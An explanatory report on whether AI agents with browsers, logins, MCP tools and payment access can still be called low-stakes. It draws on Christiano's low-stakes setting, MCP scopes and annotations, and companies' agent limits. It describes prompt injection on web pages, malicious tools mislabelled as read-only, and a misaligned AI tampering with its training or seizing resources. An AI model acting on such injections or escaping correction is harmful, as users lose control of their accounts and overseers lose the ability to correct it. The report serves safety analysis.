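# AI agents with logins, payments and tool access, and whether a deployment can still be called low-stakes

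## What makes an AI deployment low-stakes?

People call a use of artificial intelligence (AI) low-stakes when its mistakes would do little harm. Suggesting a film is low-stakes, and controlling a power grid is not. Companies, lawmakers and safety researchers use this distinction to decide which systems need strict testing and supervision. The distinction is fairly easy to draw for a chatbot, which only answers in text, but it became harder between 2024 and 2026, when companies let the same kind of AI model operate browsers, sign in to accounts and spend money.

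### From chatbots to agents

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, instead of only replying in text. A tool is a function that the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside the model. The model names a tool and supplies the inputs. The surrounding software then runs the tool and returns the result, and the model picks its next step. Manus AI, one of the examples in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), can search the web, develop software and make purchases online.

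*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute, sorts agents' tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change an outside system. An agent uses a perception tool to search for concert tickets, but needs an action tool to send an email, edit a file or transfer cryptocurrency. Some tools do one narrow job, while others, such as those that control a mouse or a web browser, let an agent do almost anything a person could do at the same screen.

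Many tools are useless without a credential, such as a password, a signed-in session or an access token, that proves the right to act in an account. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool if the user enables it, through a browser tool if the user provides the Google login, or through a tool that runs code if the user provides an access token.

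An agent's tools and credentials determine its action space, the set of actions it can take, whether or not its task needs them. Stein distinguishes action space from autonomy, which is how far an agent proceeds without human direction, and from the complexity of the goals it can pursue. For example, a user can make a coding agent more autonomous by switching off its permission requests, without changing its tools.

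The action space matters for safety because it determines whether a bad output has any direct effect. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) points out that chatbots often cause harm when people act on what they read, for example by running malicious code that a model wrote, whereas agents can cause harm directly. Stein makes a similar point about misaligned models, which tend to behave in ways their developers or users did not intend. This tendency comes from the model, but it leads to harmful action only if the agent has tools.

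### Two meanings of "low-stakes"

"Low-stakes" has an everyday meaning and a technical one. In everyday use, people call a deployment low-stakes if its task or intended use seems minor, and they don't need to know anything else about the system. Travel planning and customer service usually qualify, and several laws classify AI systems by purpose in much the same way.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined the technical term "low-stakes setting" in April 2021. It is a setting where a small number of an AI's decisions can't matter much before people are able to correct the AI. Whether a deployment meets this condition depends on the worst the system could do and how quickly people would respond, and the system's job description doesn't establish either.

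The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows how easily an AI system's job can be confused with its access. It names three features of a deployment that affect the risk of losing control of an AI system: how critical the connected systems are, what channels the AI has for affecting the world, and which actions it is authorised to take. In the report's example, a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to create new computing resources or copy out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), while a customer service chatbot does not. But a customer service agent with a login to the company's cloud account would have those opportunities too, even though its job is the same as the chatbot's.

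### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Christiano wanted a smaller version of the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people intend) that researchers could work on separately, not a way to classify products. He split the problem roughly into finding a good training objective and making sure the AI never fails disastrously in a new situation. If no small number of decisions matters much, researchers can set the second part aside for a while. The AI may behave badly when circumstances change, but people can collect data on the new circumstances and retrain it, losing little in the meantime.

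The formal version makes this exact. An AI handles *T* inputs in sequence and gives one output for each.

- *U*ₜ(*y*) is the expected value of the outcome if the AI gives output *y* at step *t* and then makes aligned decisions at every later step.
- *ρ* is an upper limit on how much *U*ₜ can differ between any two outputs. It measures how much a single decision can matter.
- *k* is the latency: people can train the AI on everything up to step *t* before it has to make its decision at step *t* + *k*.

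The goal is for the total value the system achieves to fall short of what an aligned model would achieve by at most O(*ρk*√*T*), where O means "up to a constant factor". When *T* quadruples, this permitted shortfall doubles, so the average loss allowed per decision shrinks the longer the system runs.

The guarantee is worth having only if *ρk*, the total damage the AI can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Suppose a chatbot recommends hotels, its worst recommendation costs a traveller $200, and the company retrains it after every 10,000 recommendations. Even if every recommendation is that bad, the damage between retrainings is $2 million. If a single decision could cost $1 million, the same schedule would allow $10 billion in damage.

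The definition of *U*ₜ assumes perfect behaviour after step *t*, so damage counts only to the extent that an aligned successor could not repair it. One irreversible action with large consequences is therefore enough to make *ρ* large, however well the agent behaves before and after it.

Christiano's argument for the bound starts with the difference in value, at each step, between the aligned output and the actual one. These differences add up exactly to the total shortfall because *U*ₜ assumes aligned behaviour afterwards. Keeping the sum small is a standard problem in online learning, where a model learns from each case as it arrives. For convex losses, a well-behaved class of error measures, the usual training method keeps the sum within a proven limit that grows with √*T*. Neural networks fall outside that class, and Christiano expected a similar result for them but had no proof. He also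 assumed, for the sake of argument, a perfect measure of how good each output is, whereas in practice some decisions give no clear feedback for years.

The definition depends on people being able to retrain the AI before the damage mounts up. Slow retraining makes *k* large. An AI that could tamper with its own training, or take control of resources away from people, would be worse, because people might never be able to correct it. Christiano therefore required that all the AI systems in the world, acting together, be unable to quickly corrupt the training process or seize such control, a condition that no single product can satisfy alone.

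He did not regard the setting as harmless either. He wrote that AI could still cause enormous trouble even if safeguards forced every large change to happen in thousands of small pieces, because people might not understand any of the pieces.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, objected in the comments that the low-stakes setting mostly assumes away the fact that an AI is part of the world it acts on. An AI might be able to alter the computers it runs on, and it might influence the people who decide how to train it. Shah granted that the setting still covers an AI that subtly changes its designers' preferences. But it leaves out an AI that rewrites its own reward or takes over the training process, which are among the cases that worry people most.

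Christiano replied that he was making a plausible empirical assumption. He said that for some real problems the reward is safe from tampering, so researchers working on them can ignore many of the difficulties Shah had in mind. He added that the assumption is about the problem people face and does not excuse high stakes that their own training method introduces. He conceded that the problem and the training method are not fully separate, because *U*ₜ depends partly on the training procedure. Shah agreed that an assumption about the environment is better than one about the AI's motives, because it is harder to exploit unfairly.

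This is a good defence of the setting as a research problem, but it is much less reassuring to someone deploying an agent, who has to find out whether the assumption is true. Giving the agent another credential changes the environment, so the assumption may stop being true.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how one could argue that a particular deployment is low-stakes. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe in a given context. They imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own AI research. One copy of the system answers developers' questions and cannot run code. Another works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. The company keeps training the system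 throughout. The argument that this deployment is low-stakes rests mainly on how little the system can reach and how often people correct it or reset the datacentre.

Buhl and colleagues also judge the stakes by *Z*, the smallest number of bad actions that would cause an unacceptable outcome. An agent that takes 1,000 actions and errs in one of every thousand will take one bad action on average. The deployment can tolerate that if *Z* is 50, but if *Z* is 1, a low error rate is no longer enough to show that the deployment is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each error because they can't reliably tell which errors their training would miss. Even so, they doubt that the low-stakes claim would hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

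### The argument for restricting AI to low-stakes uses

Some people draw a practical conclusion from all this: if nobody can be sure that an AI system is aligned, keep it away from anything important. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, develop a careful form of the idea. Researchers disagree about which capabilities would let an AI escape human control, and about how strong those capabilities would have to be. Governments and companies can act sooner on things outside the model, such as where they deploy it and what they allow it to do. Reduced to its simplest form, the argument for restriction runs as follows:

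1. Nobody can yet verify that an advanced AI system will always behave as intended.
2. An AI system can cause a catastrophe only through actions that its deployment makes possible.
3. The task bounds what the system can do, so a system with a minor task can take only minor actions. **(Agents put this premise in question.)**
4. People can tell minor tasks from serious ones in advance, and they will keep AI to the minor ones.
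5. Small mistakes will not add up to a catastrophe before people notice and correct them.
6. Therefore, keeping AI to minor tasks limits catastrophic risk, even if some of the systems are misaligned.

Critics can dispute several of these steps, and premises 4 and 5 depend heavily on how companies and governments behave. Premise 3, by contrast, used to be nearly true by design. A chatbot that recommended recipes could produce any text, including dangerous text, but it could do nothing else, and a person had to read the text and act on it. With an agent, the developer or the user chooses the tools separately from the task, and a general-purpose tool such as a browser lets the agent take any action the browser allows.

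Stix and colleagues do not rely on premise 3. They compare a military AI that exclusively scans and transliterates archival documents with one actively used in a targeting system, and class only the latter as high-stakes. The word "exclusively" matters because an archive system that could also send messages across the military network would be riskier, even if its description sounded just as mild. Stix and colleagues accordingly hold that the risk in ordinary deployments may be lower but is not necessarily zero. They advise deployers to ask whether the task needs each resource they give the AI, and to consider every action that resource could enable.

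A deployment may also be low-stakes even when its field is labelled high-stakes. Stix and colleagues count AI research and development among the high-stakes environments, along with the military and critical infrastructure. Buhl and colleagues describe a system that does this work and argue that its deployment could be low-stakes, provided that the offline datacentre is secure. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Stix and colleagues are judging a field of work, while Buhl and colleagues are judging a particular arrangement of machines, permissions and resets, which is what matters for the restriction argument.

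### One task, three assistants

A hotel-booking assistant illustrates the difference. Booking.com has an agent called Lola that can book trips (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*), and Google's AI Mode completes hotel bookings with ten partners in the United States (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout*). Suppose a traveller wants help arranging three nights in Lisbon, and the assistant comes in three versions.

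| Version | Tools and credentials | Worst single action |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting assistant | Hotel search only | Recommends a fraudulent hotel site |
| Calendar assistant | Hotel search and read-only access to a calendar | Discloses a private appointment to an outsider |
| Signed-in assistant | A browser signed in to the user's accounts, with email and a saved card | Resets the password of another of the user's accounts |

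An assistant that only suggests hotels can still do real damage if the traveller trusts it and pays a fraudster. But the traveller sees the suggestion first, can look the hotel up elsewhere, and has to make the payment themselves.

With read-only access, the calendar assistant cannot cancel a meeting, but it can still read one. Because its hotel searches go to outside companies, a search query could reveal the contents of an appointment, such as a medical visit, and that disclosure could not be undone. How much the assistant could disclose depends on the exact permission. Google's *CalendarScopes*, a reference page for programmers, includes one read-only permission that covers only the user's availability and another that covers any calendar the user can access, which may include calendars that colleagues have shared. The availability permission would be enough to find a hotel for three nights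 in Lisbon.

The stakes are higher when the assistant is signed in. It could book the wrong room on a non-refundable rate, but its access to the user's email is a greater danger. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Security Awareness Month* advice warns that a criminal with access to someone's email can read private information, send messages in that person's name and reset the passwords of their other accounts. An agent in a signed-in browser can do much of the same, except where the product blocks it. It could do harm without being malicious, either by making a mistake or by following a prompt injection on a hotel's web page, which is text that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. When OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, it warned that attackers might "take actions as you on logged in sites", according to Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser*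 (2025).

Product limits reduce what the agent can do. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, the agent cannot run code in the browser, download files or open other apps on the computer, and it pauses on certain sensitive sites, such as those of banks, to make sure the user is watching. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, quoted OpenAI as saying that the agent also cannot access saved passwords or autofill data. A card stored in the browser's autofill should therefore be out of reach, but the agent may still be able to use one stored in the traveller's account at a booking site, because the browser is already signed in to that account. Users can also run the agent logged out, which makes it much more like an assistant that only makes suggestions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page advises users to enable only the apps that the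 current task needs, and to avoid requests as open-ended as asking the agent to handle all their email.

The restriction argument has to cover rare events because it is supposed to hold even if the AI is misaligned. A signed-in assistant will nearly always just book the room, and in an ordinary product decision that likely outcome deserves most of the weight. But a forecast that the AI will probably behave well assumes much of what was in doubt here. Christiano's *ρ* is likewise a limit on what could happen, regardless of how often it does.

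Many agents run on the same underlying model, and Stein warns that an alignment failure in a widely used model would spread to every agent built on it. Whether a deployment is low-stakes therefore depends on the decisions that all the copies together make before the model is retrained. A single signed-in assistant might still pass as low-stakes for a company with millions of customers, because one emptied account would matter little to the company, though it would be a disaster for the customer.

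An assistant given a low-stakes task may offer to take on a higher-stakes one. In *Why Shopping Agents Are a Security and Payments Headache*, Yang reports that Yuechen Zhao, a venture capitalist, asked an agent called Instinct only to look up hotels on Booking.com, and the agent replied that it could fill out the booking form for him.

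## How do computer use and the Model Context Protocol let a model act?

Developers commonly let a model act in one of two ways. In computer use, a program shows the model a screen and performs the clicks and keystrokes the model chooses. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting an AI application to outside services that provide tools for the model to use. A hotel-booking assistant could work either way, but the actions available to it might be very different.

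### The computer-use loop

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describes a loop:

1. The developer's program sends the model a task and tells it that it can operate a computer.
2. The model replies with one or more actions. At first it often just asks for a screenshot.
3. The program carries out the actions in order.
4. The program takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model stops requesting actions and gives its answer.

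The model can take nine kinds of action: click, double-click, scroll, type, wait, press keys, drag, move the pointer or request a screenshot. In an example from OpenAI's current guide, the model selects a search box by clicking at the point 405 pixels across and 157 pixels down, then types "penguin".

A model limited to nine kinds of action can still do many different things, because what a click does depends on what is under the pointer. The same click could enlarge a photo on one page and confirm a purchase on another, so nobody can judge its stakes from its coordinates alone. Even a sensible click can go wrong if the page changes after the screenshot. One of OpenAI's sample programs therefore checks a control's position again just before clicking it.

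Some agents work from text instead of pictures. The program sends the model the words on the page and a list of its buttons and fields, and the model picks a button by name. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues) reviewed 87 agents from research published up to 2024 and found a shift from text towards images. The survey favours images because inconsistent code behind web pages makes it harder for an agent to cope with unfamiliar sites.

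An agent can also write a short script that operates the browser or desktop, the method OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra. One script can make many clicks, repeat them, or choose between them depending on what is on the page. Sager and colleagues call such code a "dynamic action space". Scripts save time, but they make supervision less detailed, because someone who approves a script approves every step in it, including steps that depend on pages nobody has looked at yet.

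With all these methods, the model only makes requests. When OpenAI's system marks a request as "completed", the model has finished writing it, but the developer's program still has to carry it out. The program can also refuse the request, so developers can use it to limit the agent without relying on the model's good behaviour.

### Why an agent inherits the user's session

When a person signs in to a website, the site usually gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. The site treats any request with that cookie as coming from the user. If an agent clicks a button in the same browser, the browser sends the same cookie, so the agent can generally do whatever the site allows the user to do, without needing the password.

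The login belongs to the browser rather than to the model. OpenAI reminds developers that continuing a conversation with a model does not restore a browser session or a login. It matters more for safety that a new conversation starts with access to every account the browser is signed in to, even if the user has mentioned none of them.

An ordinary login also covers far more than one task. A traveller usually cannot restrict a booking site login to searching, so an agent that is signed in can also cancel other trips, change the contact address or pay with a stored card. Some sites ask for the password or a one-time code again before a sensitive step, which helps, but each site decides which steps count as sensitive.

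OpenAI says computer use can reach "the same sites, forms, and workflows that a person can" and tells developers to treat this as a security boundary. It advises them to run the agent in an isolated browser or virtual machine and to list the sites the agent may visit. Its current guide also recommends a fresh browser profile, which has no saved sessions the agent could use. The user then has to sign in to each site the task needs, which is less convenient but keeps the agent out of the user's other accounts.

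### How far developers can restrict a browser

A developer can restrict computer use tightly. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, the model has to find the pickup code for a parcel on a fictional web page. The program allows only screenshots and left clicks on one control, blocks the page's network requests, and closes the browser at the end. In another demonstration, the model makes a visitor badge for someone called Mira, and the program lets it type only that name and click only the button that creates the badge.

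These agents use the same general method as agents that browse the open web, but they can do almost no harm. Their developer could set such tight limits only because they knew the page and the correct actions in advance. People usually want a browser agent for sites its developer has never seen. A list of permitted sites is easier to write, but it leaves the agent free to do anything the user's account allows on those sites.

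OpenAI also offers a more restrictive method called Decisions, for applications where every permitted action and its exact inputs are already defined. The model picks an action from a list, such as sending a customer's message to the billing team, technical support or a reviewer, and the application carries it out. A person could read the whole list in a few seconds, which would be impossible with all the actions available in a browser.

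### How MCP lists and calls tools

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, it has since donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, so that it belongs to the wider community. The protocol's July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported that the main software kits for building with MCP were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month.

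Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the current specification, divides the work between three kinds of software:

- The **host** is the application that the user deals with, such as a chat app. It connects the model to everything else, applies security rules and handles the user's consent.
- A **client** is a component inside the host that communicates with exactly one server.
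- A **server** is a program that offers tools. It may run on the user's own computer or on a company's machines.

An assistant might have one client for a hotel company's server and another for a calendar server. Neither server should be able to see the other or read the whole conversation. The host combines the information, so the hotel company should learn about an appointment only if the host sends it something that mentions one.

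To find out what a server offers, the client sends it a request called `tools/list`. The server returns a description of each tool, and the host passes these to the model. Here is a short description of an imaginary hotel-search tool in MCP's format:

```json
{
  "name": "search_hotels",
  "description": "Find hotels with free rooms",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": { "type": "string" },
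      "arrival": { "type": "string" },
      "nights": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["city", "arrival", "nights"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

The `inputSchema` part lists the inputs that the tool accepts. When the model decides to use the tool, the client sends a call like this one, shown without some routine fields:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
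    "name": "search_hotels",
    "arguments": { "city": "Lisbon", "arrival": "2027-03-12", "nights": 3 }
  }
}
```

The server then runs the search and returns the results. The cycle resembles the computer-use loop, except that each step is a call to a named tool. A call to `search_hotels` means roughly the same thing every time, so a user can reasonably allow it in advance. Anthropic lets users set permissions for each action, such as "always allow", "needs approval" and "block". A user might always let Claude read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation.

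The Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Tools* (2026) requires servers to check the inputs they receive, but only recommends that a person be able to refuse any tool call. A host that calls every tool automatically can therefore still comply. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* quotes the MCP specification's acknowledgement that the protocol can create "arbitrary data access and code execution paths". The protocol cannot enforce consent or tool safety by itself, so both depend on the people who build the hosts, clients and servers.

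### How scopes limit access

MCP's system for granting access builds on OAuth, the technology behind the screens that ask whether one app may use your account with another. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes what happens when a client contacts a protected server for the first time:

1. The server refuses the request and tells the client where to find the login service. It should also name the scopes that the client needs. A scope is a named permission, such as `files:read`.
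2. The client opens a login page, where the user signs in and approves the access.
3. The login service gives the client an access token, a credential that represents this approval.
4. The client attaches the token to every request. The server checks that the login service issued the token for that particular server and that its scopes cover the requested action.

A token of this kind can be much safer than a signed-in browser because it works at only one server and can grant less access than the user has. Its scopes set those limits. Google, for example, has a scope that allows access only to calendar availability. A server may also omit tools that the token's scopes don't cover from its list, so the model never sees them.

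An agent's scopes can grow during a task. If an agent with `files:read` tries to edit a file, the server should refuse and name the missing scope, `files:write`. A client acting for a user should then request a new token that covers both scopes and try again. This lets an agent start with little access and ask for more only when it needs it, as the Model Context Protocol security guide recommends. But the procedure has no step for giving a scope back, so a long task can leave an agent with more access than its next task requires.

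Scopes help only if the server's developer divides the permissions sensibly. If a server does not name the scopes it needs, the client requests every scope the server advertises. The security guide justifies this by saying that a general-purpose client rarely knows which scopes a task needs, while the user can decide on the consent screen. That seems optimistic if the screen shows a long list of technical permissions. The guide itself warns that users may decline such requests altogether, and it lists using catch-all scopes such as `full-access` as a common mistake by developers.

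*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes a real case in which users of the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, gave its tools blanket permission to act for them. The tools could get read and write access to both private and public collections of code. A malicious or compromised tool could therefore copy private material into a public collection, even if the user wanted help with only one project.

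The system of scopes is optional. The NSA found that many implementations omit authentication, and that many of the others do not distinguish permission to read from permission to change or delete. A server that runs on the user's computer normally gets its credentials from that computer rather than through this procedure. The Model Context Protocol security guide warns that such a server runs with the same privileges as the client, so installing one is much like installing any other program.

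### Labels for read-only and destructive tools

The `readOnlyHint` in the example above is an annotation, a label with which a server's developer describes how a tool behaves. Annotations joined the specification in March 2025. They are low-stakes and high-stakes labels written into the protocol itself, and they apply to single tools instead of whole deployments. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains the four that describe behaviour:

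| Annotation | What it describes | What a client should assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves everything unchanged | The tool may change things |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something, instead of only adding to it | The changes may be destructive |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether a client can safely repeat the same call | Repeating the call may not be safe |
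| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with an open-ended outside world, such as the web | The tool does so |

The defaults are cautious because a tool's developer may not have annotated it. Many servers have no annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

Clients mostly use annotations to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. A host might run a read-only tool immediately but show a warning before running a destructive one. This is useful if the annotations are accurate, but the tool's developer writes them, and the protocol doesn't check them against what the tool does. A malicious developer could mark a tool that deletes the user's files as read-only, and a host that relied on the annotation would run it without asking.

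That is why the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In the original discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use an annotation it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. As a compromise, the maintainers decided to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

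A company that runs its own MCP servers has good reason to believe their labels, while someone who installs an unknown server from the internet does not. But according to the Model Context Protocol blog, most clients trust any server the user has installed. A client may therefore rely on a malicious server's misleading labels.

Even when a developer labels a tool honestly, the label can omit what matters to the user. A read-only tool can disclose a medical appointment. A tool that books a non-refundable room deletes nothing, so its developer could reasonably mark it as non-destructive, even though the traveller can't get the money back. None of the four annotations records how much a tool can spend or whether anyone can undo what it does.

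The maintainers likewise write that the risk of a tool for searching email depends on what other tools the agent has. They call an annotation a hint rather than a contract, and they advise developers who need a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. A scope is closer to a contract, since a properly built server refuses requests that the token does not cover.

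### What changed in 2026

MCP's maintainers published a new version of the specification on 28 July 2026. Most of the changes listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) concern how the software communicates. Earlier versions began each connection with a handshake and could keep a session open afterwards. Now every request carries the information the server needs to handle it, so a company can spread requests across many machines more easily.

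Some of the changes do affect control over agents. Requests sent over the web must now name the tool in a header, outside the main message, so a company's network equipment can apply rules to particular tools without reading it. The new version also tightens the checks on login services, to stop an attacker who controls one service from obtaining another's credentials.

The specification also adds a way for a server to interrupt a call to request input, such as a confirmation. The client then repeats the original call with the answer attached. Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase said in the Model Context Protocol announcement that Supabase's tools would be able to confirm the cost of a new project, or check before running a query that would delete data. The developer of a database tool is well placed to know when a query is dangerous, but the server receives only the client's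 answer and can't verify that a person gave it.

The Agentic AI Foundation explains that an agent on a long task may work across several systems and need more privileges along the way. The new version clarifies that clients should keep the scopes they already requested when they ask for more. This prevents interruptions, but it is also why an agent's access tends to accumulate.

Removing sessions gave server developers more to get right. A shopping server, for example, can no longer use the connection to track which basket belongs to whom. Instead, it gives each basket an identifier, which the model includes in later calls. The server should check on every call that the basket belongs to the caller. If it doesn't, an attacker who obtains the identifier could alter someone else's order. SecurityWeek quotes the security company Akamai as saying that the changes "fundamentally reshape where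 security responsibilities reside".

The list of changes doesn't include any to the annotations. Several proposals would extend them, for instance by marking sensitive data, but the Model Context Protocol working group on annotations still listed these as drafts in spring 2026. The group was also debating whether to let a tool's label change between calls, which would suit a tool whose risk depends on its inputs, such as one that can either read or erase a database.

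### Two routes to a hotel room

The hotel-booking assistant shows how much a model's ability to act depends on its tools rather than on the protocol. Each version below could have the same instruction, to arrange three nights in Lisbon.

| Route | What the assistant can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP server with hotel search only | Search for rooms | The one tool on offer |
| MCP server with search and booking | Search for rooms and book them with that company | The tools on offer and the scopes the user approved |
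| Browser signed in to the user's accounts | Almost anything the user could do on those sites | The sites' own checks and the browser product's rules |
| Code execution on the user's computer, without a sandbox | Run programs and read or change the user's files | The permissions of the user's account on the computer |

If a model has only the hotel-search tool, the premise that a minor task allows only minor actions is nearly true again, because the hotel company has built the task's limits into the tool. Even a confused or misaligned model cannot cancel another trip if it has no tool for doing so. A search could still leak private information, which is partly why the specification recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before sending them.

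A model using a browser can book almost any hotel, including a small guesthouse that will never build an MCP server, and can handle problems that no tool developer anticipated. That flexibility is a good reason to use a browser, but the browser also gives the model access to actions that the booking doesn't need.

A service that uses MCP can still give a model broad access. For example, an MCP server can offer control of a browser as a tool. The Model Context Protocol specification includes an example tool called `execute_sql`, which accepts any database query as text. Depending on the database account's permissions, a single call could look up one reservation or delete all of them. A hotel company that wanted a narrower tool could offer `get_reservation`, which would also count as one tool on an MCP server but would only accept a booking number and return one record.

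A server can also change after the user has approved it. The NSA describes a simple weather service that someone deploys without restrictions and later adapts to process sensitive information about people or property at a location. It warns that servers users already trust can often gain new capabilities without asking for approval again. A host could compare the current tool descriptions with the ones the user approved and ask again if they differ. That would catch a new `book_room` tool on the hotel server, but it would miss a change to the code behind `search_hotels` if the company left the description the same.

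## What did companies once forbid their agents to do, and what do they allow now?

The companies that first let AI models operate computers banned the models from taking some actions. OpenAI, for example, trained its first browser agent to decline bank transactions. For other actions, they required the user to step in, such as by typing a password or approving a purchase. By December 2026, OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse, two consumer assistants, could sign in with stored passwords and keep working while their users were away.

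The companies relaxed their old limits unevenly. OpenAI's agent was still supposed to refuse bank transfers in July 2025, and OpenAI and Meta still ask users to approve purchases. Logins changed most, with software now supplying the password that the user once had to type.

| Date | Product | Refused | Needed the user | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude computer use, for developers | Some account creation and social media posts | Confirming payments and other weighty decisions (advice only) | General control of a computer |
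| January 2025 | Operator | Bank transactions, stock trades, high-stakes decisions | Entering passwords and card details, approving purchases and emails, watching on sensitive sites | Shopping, bookings, forms |
| May 2025 | o3 Operator | Bank transactions, high-stakes decisions | Approving purchases and emails, watching on sensitive sites | The same tasks, with fewer mistaken refusals |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Bank transfers, gambling, regulated goods | Entering passwords, approving purchases, watching on sensitive sites | The same tasks, plus running code and reading connected apps |
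| October 2025 | The agent in Atlas | Running code in the browser, downloading files, using saved passwords | Watching on sensitive sites | Acting on sites where the user has already signed in |
| July 2026 | Claude with 1Password | Not established | Authorising the use of a login | Signing in with stored passwords |
| September 2026 | Muse | No task named at launch | Approving emails and purchases | Browsing, negotiating, working after the user closes the app |
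| September to December 2026 | Dots | Not established | Approving sign-ins and purchases | Continuing work across connected apps and websites |

### Anthropic's advice to start with low-risk tasks

Anthropic released computer use as a public beta on 22 October 2024. In the launch post, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), the company encouraged developers "to begin exploration with low-risk tasks" because Claude still had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming.

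This was advice to developers rather than a restriction on Claude, and Anthropic did not define a low-risk task. Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks on which people generally score 70–75%. By March 2025 OpenAI's computer-use model had reached 38.1%. Advice based on a model's lack of skill becomes less relevant as models improve, although a more skilful model can do more harm with the same login if something goes wrong.

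Even a clumsy model could do permanent damage during a harmless task. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording while staff were filming launch demonstrations, losing all the footage.

Anthropic's developer guide, *Computer use (beta)*, gave more specific advice. It told developers to run Claude in an isolated environment with few privileges, limit it to approved sites, and avoid giving it account logins. It also recommended that a person confirm financial transactions. Anthropic therefore did not rule out payments, but it left developers to add the human check themselves.

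Anthropic limited Claude's ability to create accounts and share content on social media, and built systems to steer it away from registering web domains or using government websites. The company linked these measures to the approaching US elections, and indicated in its developer guide that it might later change the social media limits. It is unclear how long the limits lasted.

Anthropic said it released computer use while the skill was still unreliable so that it could work through the safety problems "before the stakes are too high". It assigns its models to safety levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, and it judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed only the second level. It also warned that computer use might worsen the catastrophic risks of later models. By this reasoning, the stakes depended on the model's capabilities as well as the task, so the same task could become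 riskier when a developer switched to a newer model.

### How OpenAI sorted Operator's actions

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 to US subscribers on its Pro plan. The launch post, *Introducing Operator* (2025), suggested errands such as ordering groceries and filling in forms. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI rated the tasks users might set, and the actions within them, by how much harm each could do and how easily it could be reversed. Buying shoes, for instance, involves searching, opening the checkout page and paying, but only the payment needed special safeguards.

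OpenAI used four kinds of limit:

- Operator declined some tasks altogether, including bank transactions, stock trades and high-stakes decisions, such as a decision on a job application.
- It handed control to the user to enter passwords and card details, and took no screenshots in the meantime.
- It asked for approval before significant actions, such as placing an order or sending an email.
- On sensitive sites, such as email, it paused if the user stopped watching. OpenAI called this "watch mode".

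This system was more precise than labeling the whole product low-stakes. Ordering groceries is a minor task, but Operator still had to stop before placing the order.

OpenAI had evidence that ordinary tasks needed such checks. Before adding safeguards, it gave the model 100 requests like those it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The model made 13 troublesome mistakes. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes, but OpenAI considered the other five irreversible to some degree or possibly severe. In those five, the model emailed the wrong person, ordered the wrong food, put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication, and twice removed labels from many emails at once. None of the five involved a bank or a stock market, so a ban on obviously serious tasks would not have prevented them. OpenAI relied mainly on approvals instead.

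OpenAI planned for harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model and attacks by hostile websites, and a ban on moving money can help in all three cases. If a web page contains hidden instructions to empty an account, the agent may follow them far enough to open the bank's website but still refuse to make the transfer. Dropping such a ban would therefore remove a defence against attackers as well as a restriction on users.

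OpenAI made users enter their own passwords even though the model could do it. In a test without safeguards, the company gave the model an email address and password for a DNA supplier's website, and it signed in and reached the page for uploading an order in all ten attempts.

### Bank transfers and stock trades

OpenAI said Operator would refuse banking tasks at "this early stage", which suggested that it might allow them later. In a test with artificial examples, Operator refused 94% of the tasks it was supposed to refuse. Training an agent to refuse bank transfers does not make them impossible, so an assessment of the worst the agent could do still has to include them.

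OpenAI trained the model to refuse stock trades, and in its usage rules it told customers not to use Operator to automate decisions in "high consequence domains like stock trading". OpenAI gave that use as an example of carrying out regulated activity without complying with the law, so it is unclear whether the rule covered a customer who did comply.

In March 2025 OpenAI offered the underlying model to selected developers, who could write its standing instructions. OpenAI acknowledged that this gave people more ways to make the model do things its policy prohibited. The company kept some automatic safety checks and recommended that developers supervise the model closely.

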